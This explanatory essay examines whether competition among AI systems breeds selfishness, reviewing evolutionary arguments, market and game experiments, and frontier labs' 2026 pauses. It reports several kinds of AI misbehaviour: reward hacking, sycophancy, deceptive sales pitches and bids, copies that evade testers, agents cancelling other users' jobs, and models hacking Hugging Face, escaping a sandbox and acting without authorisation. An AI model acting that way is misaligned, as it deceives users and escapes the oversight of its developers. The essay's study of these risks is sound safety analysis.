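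The formula shows that people can intervene in two ways, by changing which systems succeed or by correcting the trait in each new version. In the market example, withdrawing or retraining one in eleven copies of the variant at each release would cancel its 10 percent advantage.

### Wild evolution or breeding?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders kept obedient dogs and killed dogs that bit people, or at least did not breed from them. The dogs varied and some left more descendants than others, yet many breeds became meek. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI systems have so far been domesticated by this standard, because developers decide which ones to train, release and retire.

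To make the comparison more precise, Boudry and Friederich use the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions, from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. The table applies his dimensions, and some of their own, to AI.

| Dimension | Textbook evolution | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate changes |
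| Size of changes | Usually small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages at once |
| Reasons for success | Mainly the individual's own traits | Also price, marketing and ownership |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, buyers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think it matters most who does the selecting. A wild animal that doesn't look after itself usually leaves fewer young, but people with foresight can select for quite different traits. Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection weakens when lineages mix, as they do when companies borrow one another's ideas. This second argument is less convincing, because bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, and resistance spreads faster as a result.

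They add that competition between companies can select for safety, as it did in aviation, where passengers avoid airlines that crash. But a plane crash is easy to notice and trace to an airline. An AI system that gradually makes a company dependent on it may never cause anything that looks like an accident.

Breeding also produces traits that breeders did not want. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous. One was the Lenape, which American breeders tested for frying and released in 1967 because it made excellent crisps. They withdrew it three years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

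Hens are an even closer parallel, because breeding can make them selfish. Breeders usually choose the hens that lay the most eggs, but in a crowded cage a hen may do well partly by bullying the others. The geneticist William Muir instead selected hens by how well their whole group did. He reported in 1996 that the yearly death rate in the crowded cages had fallen from 68 percent in the second generation to 9 percent in the fourth. A company that judges AI agents one at a time, by how much work each finishes, could likewise favour agents that get in one another's way. Muir's results also support Boudry and Friederich, since he fixed the problem within a few generations by changing what he selected for.

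Muir was free to do this, but an AI company may not be. Hendrycks therefore refuses to separate natural from artificial selection. He thinks the people nominally in charge usually have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so most industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that he has changed the meaning of the term. His three conditions cover any kind of selection, including breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals.

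Boudry and Friederich are right about the evidence, but Hendrycks is right that breeders under pressure may have little choice. A company can't easily keep a system that its customers reject, which protects the customers but does little for anyone else. If a trading system makes money for its owner by misleading other investors, the owner has good reason to keep it. The harm to the other investors is an externality, and the owner, as the breeder, is still getting the system he wants. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated does not mean safe. Some breeders select dogs for fighting, and armies will select AI systems that are good at killing.

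### Do people choose AI systems that serve them?

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 percent without a formal model, although biology and economics have many such models. Cowen says a model should include two simple facts. People will use and recommend AI systems that please them, and few want a ruthless assistant. People can also give AI systems incentives, as employers do with workers they can't watch all day. If a system did no useful work, people would stop investing in it.

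This complaint is fair, because Hendrycks shows that pressures towards selfishness exist, but not that they are stronger than the pressure to be useful. In the market example, a selfish trait that raises sales by 10 percent still dies out if it annoys enough customers to lower sales by 15 percent. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model of AI evolution, but nobody has measured these pressures well enough to justify a figure like 80 percent.

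However, an AI system can please people without serving them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. When it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many people complained that it brought the old one back for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from its chatbot in February 2026.

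Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service for another six months, which makes its charm a selfish trait in Hendrycks's sense, whether or not it harmed them. This did not require GPT-4o to want to survive. OpenAI could still retire it, as a breeder can stop breeding a line of dogs.

Incentives have a similar weakness, because they reward what people can measure. If a manager judges an AI accountant by how few errors auditors find, the accountant can score well by making fewer errors or by hiding them better.

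If developers and buyers keep the systems that obey and discard the rest, AI should become submissive rather than selfish. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to think that language models start out that way. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave animals drives such as thirst by eliminating those that lacked them. Language models, in contrast, produce answers for other people and take their goals from users' instructions. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive to preserve themselves or to dominate anyone. Boudry gives much the same answer, "nothing much", in the subtitle of *What Does AI Want?*.

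This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a lust for power, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, whose definition of selfishness does not require any drives. A user's instructions can also give a system a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Heylighen rejects this argument as well, arguing that real situations involve too many possibilities for any system to calculate the best way to achieve a fixed goal. But a system does not need to calculate the best way to do anything to see that being switched off would interrupt its task.

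Whether submissiveness protects people also depends on who gives the orders. A burglar's obedient assistant helps him rob other people's houses.

### AI that can evolve

*Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, considers what would happen if people lost control of AI's evolution. It describes AI as evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control.

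The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Stuff reports that Müller and colleagues accept that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe while people keep control of it, as breeders do with animals. Boudry and Friederich accept that "feral" AI systems, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, would be a grave danger. The two sides disagree about how likely people are to lose control.

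Müller and colleagues think that breeding for intelligence could itself lead to a loss of control. Farmers bred cattle for milk and meat, which did not make the cattle better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and get around their controls. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that a system would not need human-level intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes the behaviour of the animals it infects.

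They also argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1 percent of all copies of an AI system are selfish and spread 10 percent faster than ordinary ones. At each release, testers catch and withdraw 20 percent of the selfish copies. But one in a hundred selfish copies happens to behave well under test conditions, so testers never catch it or its successors.

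| Share of all copies | At the start | After 50 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 98.8% | 42% |
| Selfish and easy to catch | 0.99% | 0.002% | Almost none |
| Selfish and hard to catch | 0.01% | 1.2% | 58% |

After 50 releases, the testers find almost nothing, although selfish copies are slightly more common than at the start. After another 50, most copies are selfish.

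Boudry and Friederich object that arguments about deceptive AI are circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has any reason to hide its selfishness. In this example, the testers remove the copies they recognise and leave the rest, so no system needs to hide anything on purpose. But Boudry and Friederich also say that nobody has given a compelling reason why such a trait would build up over many generations without developers responding. The example partly supports them, because it assumes that the testers use the same tests for 100 releases. If the testers introduced a new test after release 50 that caught a fifth of the hidden copies each time, those copies would become rarer again, so imperfect control can be enough if developers improve it faster than evasion spreads.

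In a July 2026 exchange in a scientific journal, Boudry said that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of Darwinian evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which is a poor way to find rare, catastrophic failures. By the rule for surgeons, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the risk per use could still be as high as 0.03 percent. With a million uses a day, that would allow 300 failures every day. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

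Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution, and copying alone does not meet the conditions for natural selection.

They defend early action with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also say that when society could collapse, people must plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The declaration supports cheap measures now, such as keeping track of which AI systems can copy themselves, but it does not support this stronger rule, which could justify almost any cost.

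### How to change what spreads

Hendrycks proposes using many remedies at once because, he admits, each has gaps. Developers could train AI systems to weigh several moral views, as a parliament does, instead of maximising one goal. This might prevent extreme behaviour, but AI systems often exploit loopholes in their goals. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to collect points by circling through the same three targets without finishing the race. Developers could also add an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and build tools to inspect a system's internal workings so that they don't have to rely on its behaviour in tests.

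Hendrycks also suggests that AI systems, with people's help, could band together to restrain any system that tried to seize power. He calls this group a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would work only if no single system were stronger than all the others together, and it would be disastrous if it turned against people. He would not give AI systems rights for at least several decades, because if they had rights, people might be unable to switch off the dangerous ones.

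Finally, he asks companies and countries to cooperate to reduce the competition itself. His argument implies that this is the most important remedy, since companies will remove a conscience that slows their systems down unless their rivals have to install one too.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose rules that an inspector could check. The inspector would assess whether a system can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether these can change, whether anything makes some variants spread faster, and whether the system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account. A chatbot that starts afresh in every conversation would score low. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, keeps the versions that earn the most and rents computers to run them would have all five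 properties.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records showing which prompts, tools and models each version came from. Systems would not be allowed to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant. These rules would not stop a company from developing a system that harms people outside it, but they would make it harder for AI to escape human control unnoticed.

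Müller and colleagues want people to keep central control over the reproduction of AI, and say this control must be "absolute and complete". That is no longer possible for models that developers have already published openly. Such control would also give enormous power to whoever held it. Governments could more easily control where large numbers of copies run, because the owners of data centres can refuse customers and cut off the electricity.

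## What happens in experiments when AI systems compete?

Dan Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, while his critics expect buyers to choose systems that serve them. Since 2024, researchers have started testing such predictions by having language models compete in simulated markets and games and recording what wins.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to Moloch, Scott Alexander's name for a multipolar trap.

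In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote competing sales pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 20 customers with different biographies, who each chose the pitch they would buy from. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. The other two tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements based on the biographies of candidates for Congress and social media posts based on news articles. In every task, El and Zou instructed the model to stay true to the source.

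The second kind of training usually worked better. Llama's new sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56 percent of comparisons, and Qwen's new social media posts won 57.5 percent. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked the messages for dishonest or harmful content. The table converts El and Zou's percentages into the approximate number of messages flagged out of 1,024.

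| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 9 | 13 | 23 | 27 |
| Populist language in elections | 273 | 306 | 236 | 256 |
| Disinformation in elections | 58 | 74 | 52 | 66 |
| Disinformation on social media | 17 | 49 | 80 | 57 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 16 | 19 | 10 | 14 |

Nine of the ten counts rose. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular.

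Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Qwen's misrepresentations rose by 40 percent, but that is only four more pitches. Researchers would need roughly 13,000 pitches from each version of the model to distinguish a rise of that size from chance. The jump in Qwen's social media disinformation is much harder to attribute to chance.

Success and dishonesty are also less closely linked than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share (for Llama) alongside a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation (for Qwen), but these figures come from different models.

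The checks were crude. GPT-4o counted any number not in the source as disinformation, but ignored false statements without numbers. For example, it caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but would have missed one that blamed the wrong group.

The audience was also artificial, and one of its members was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populist language still rose, and so did misrepresentation in sales. But on average, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

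El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56 percent of 925 choices. This is close to the result with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But the participants never received a product. One pitch promised a silicone watch case, though the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer who received a plastic case could have returned it and left a bad review.

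The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group trained on randomly chosen messages. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from the training process itself. They also did not test whether rivalry matters, and a company with no competitors would still want its advertisements to sell more. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: rewarding a model for persuading people who can't check its statements can make it less honest.

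### The update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows similar pressure on a real product. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models by scoring their answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a score based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition, together with other changes, weakened the influence of its main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

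OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, saw by April 27 that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

Users therefore influenced selection twice, through the ratings used in training and the trial before release. But OpenAI overruled them within days, as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do. It could act quickly because flattery is easy to see once people look for it.

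This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials go well. If users do prefer flattery, OpenAI could lose customers by keeping this promise.

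### Breeding agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the control group that El and Zou lacked. Each market had 20 AI agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each round, every agent did the same calculation with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of play money for any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The market thus selected instructions. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback.

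One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote, so an agent lost money if it wrote more than 100 tokens per answer. At the start, agents in both markets were right 37 percent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer.

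After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94 percent in the first market and fallen to 10 percent in the second. The successful instructions in the second market included "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control group in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy there went from 38 to 67 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions therefore does not explain why accuracy fell in the second market.

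The same process favoured good work under one payment rule and useless work under the other. This fits Boudry and Friederich's argument that the result depends on who sets the criterion for success. But it also shows how people can get a trait they never specifically rewarded. Agents need tokens to work through a calculation, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. Similarly, chickens bred for fast growth went lame.

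The second market is unrealistic because its customers pay for answers without ever checking them. Real customers would soon notice mistakes in arithmetic, but they often can't tell whether legal or medical advice is right, so cheap, confident answers that are wrong could keep selling for much longer in those fields.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents bid for contracts from a client who could not verify their claims. After one session, each agent rewrote its own instructions to do better. When the rules allowed lying, a larger Qwen model went from winning 12 percent of its bids to 56 percent, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but this overstates the result, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of agents competed to leave successors. The agents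 had also made false claims in at least 80 percent of sessions before any rewriting, even without permission to lie.

Other agents misled each other much less often. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents ran on 13 advanced models and were told to make a profit, but were told nothing about honesty. About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

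Most of these emails contained false claims, and many may have been careless. The agents could have checked all 137 of their false statements about payments against their bank records. Li and colleagues could confirm bad intent in only 15 percent of the problem emails for which they had a record of the agent's reasoning. Agents also became less likely to send such emails as the year went on.

Among the vending agents, models that made more money when they ran a business alone were no more likely to send dishonest emails when they had rivals. Nobody selected the models for success, but in this setting, choosing the most profitable ones might not have favored the least honest. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only 12 models, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the same models were more honest without competitors.

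### Does cooperation survive selection?

A selfish system could still lose to a group of cooperative ones, as selfish animals sometimes do. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which 12 agents took turns giving. The recipient got twice what the giver gave up, so all the agents could grow rich if they were all generous, but each did better in the short run by keeping everything. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' advice and then wrote their own strategies.

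Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of five runs, while agents running on GPT-4o became less generous in all five. The first generation's generosity seems to have mattered. On average, it gave away at least half of what it had in those three Claude runs, and slightly less than half in the other two.

These models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection. Even without selection, Claude may write more generous strategies each time it revises someone's advice, and GPT-4o may write meaner ones. A control group with survivors chosen at random, like the one in the arithmetic market, would separate the two explanations.

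In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users selected among AI assistants. Each of 512 users had an assistant built on one of three small models and instructed to serve either the group or the user alone. Users compared earnings with one another and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare measures total earnings on a scale from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

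| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for something that everyone shares | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough people pay | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that can run out | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group size affects cooperation in the first game. Each unit that a player contributes is doubled and shared equally among the whole group. In a group of four, the player gets half a unit back, so cooperating means losing half a unit. In a group of 64, the player gets back only a thirty-second of a unit and loses nearly all of the contribution. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. Some consist entirely of cooperators, who earn so much that others copy them.

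The experiment is good evidence that copying success can spread selfishness in large, anonymous groups. But the researchers supplied the selfish instructions, so it can't show that selfishness would arise without being prompted. Unlike the fishers of Alanya, the assistants also could not talk to one another or recognise cheats. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of assistants would need something like reputations, communication or limits on what each can do.

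Models that companies have released show a mild trend in the other direction. According to *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), in most model families, newer versions judge givers in such games by standards that encourage more cooperation than older versions' standards did. Developers select these models and may want cooperative ones for their own reasons.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

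People can also end up worse off when nobody selects anything, just because each has a separate agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each agent served one user. They used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue before a deadline, patients booking at a full clinic, and friends arranging a meal or a trip.

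The single agent did better in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64 percent of the best possible result for the researchers, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. For the programmers, the figures were 92 and 81 percent. In the group bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of the failures look like poor coordination rather than greed. In the largest research teams, many agents never did anything. In the group bookings, agents had nearly always received a user's request before they paid, but often hadn't read it. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed bookings succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran the bookings without that change. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success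 rate of Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent.

But some agents harmed other users. In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Teams usually got more valuable work done in the runs where this happened. William Muir made hens less aggressive by selecting whole groups for their output, but a company that selected teams of AI agents the same way might favour those that harm other users.

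The experiment shows that an agent can serve its own user reasonably and still leave the group worse off. It involved no training or copying, so it doesn't show that such behaviour would spread. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a shared goal doesn't guarantee safety either, citing the harm that OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face. Using one agent for everyone would avoid some of these problems, but rival companies or countries would have to agree on who controls it.

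### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would have to separate the effects of competition, selection and ordinary training. Researchers could have copies of a current frontier model run real online shops over several generations. In some markets, each new generation would train on examples from the most profitable shops, and in others on examples the researchers picked at random. Some markets would have one seller and others ten. If dishonesty grew only when profit decided which examples were used, selection would be the cause, and if it also grew only where shops had rivals, competition would be a cause too.

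Customers would need to spend their own money and be able to return goods, warn others and decide whether to buy again, since this is how markets are supposed to punish dishonesty. The researchers would also have to measure harm to people who bought nothing. To detect changes in rare behaviour, they would need people to check many thousands of messages against the facts.

The main disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about the developers, so the experiment should include them. Some could pay to test and retrain their models, while their rivals spent nothing on safety. If the careful developers kept their customers, Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding would look much stronger. If they lost customers until they gave up their tests, Hendrycks would be right that competition takes the choice away from them.

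Such an experiment would be expensive and would probably deceive some real customers. The researchers would have to keep purchases small and repay anyone who lost money, so they would learn more about everyday dishonesty than about rare disasters.

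## Are AI companies able to slow down?

In 2025 and 2026, several frontier AI companies said that the industry was moving too fast, and some of them held back for a while although their rivals were free to carry on. This was a natural experiment in whether competitors can slow down. Nobody controlled the conditions, so the results are messy, but the companies' written policies, pauses and releases show how much restraint they managed when many of their own leaders wanted it.

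### Promises with exceptions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out the safety measures it would require at each level of danger in a model. The company promised to pause training if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could put those measures in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

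In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception in a footnote, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar provision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, a condition OpenAI included to avoid a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards in turn so as not to fall behind.

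Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99, 98 and 60 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. A rule like OpenAI's would let the first two companies weaken their safeguards to any level above 60 percent, provided the overall risk hardly rose. That condition might be met, because attackers the stricter companies turn away can go to the third. This reasoning works for misuse but not for loss of control, where a second unsafe system adds its own risk. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75 percent.

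In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay a model if the company had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

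This change is the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, because the company that had made the firmest promise withdrew it and gave competition as the reason. The reasoning is defensible, since in the two-firm race a careful firm with a fast rival does worst. But the change means that Anthropic's restraint now depends on its position in the race.

### Pauses in the summer of 2026

Anthropic returned to the subject in June, writing that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* describes Anthropic's proposal as short on specifics. The company suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model,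 and wanted the leading labs to take part and prove that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine that the call was insincere and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

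The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. Signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this research, but do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

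John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge matters in an assurance game, where a careful company needs to know that its rivals would be careful too. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

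In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was also slowing releases. The August pause may have been a continuation of July's. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it did so after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

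These pauses show that a frontier company can stop training for weeks without collapsing. But each followed the company's own accident, and a company that can't contain its newest model protects itself as well as others by stopping. The summer's pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether companies would hold back from a danger that had not yet embarrassed them.

### An essay, an accord and a shelved model

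In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

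Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first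 step without waiting for others.

Rivals said similar things. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI staff he was considering a voluntary pause together with other labs. Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. In a comment on the July statement, Stephanie Chan of Google counts Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who have publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

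On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Among other things, companies should let outsiders evaluate their work and have their boards supervise it independently. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, and it mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

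OpenAI launched products the same day, including a personal assistant, that were meant to make AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

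OpenAI made a more definite sacrifice that week when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withdrawing a model before its release is real restraint, although customers don't want an assistant that deceives them either. The decision fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison of developers to breeders who discard bad stock.

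### What the companies released

The autumn was also one of the busiest periods for releases so far. The table lists the steps three companies took to slow down alongside some of what they released between July and November 2026.

| Company | Steps towards slowing down | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training in summer and in September; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, a personal assistant |
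| Anthropic | Paused some training for several weeks; put back its next training run | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Signed the White House accord | Four models in seven weeks |

The fourth Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). One of the other three was at first open only to selected users.

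Models also improved faster than before. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of ability into one index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 on November 9, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI was still at the front despite having shelved GPT-6.1.

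These scores show that the industry as a whole had not slowed down by November. The pauses may still have worked, because a pause in training should reduce what companies release months later, and the companies had probably begun work on the autumn's models before or during the summer. To judge the effect of the pauses, researchers would need to know when each company had planned to finish its next model and when it did.

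### The November delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. The summer's pauses, by contrast, were responses to particular incidents.

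Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

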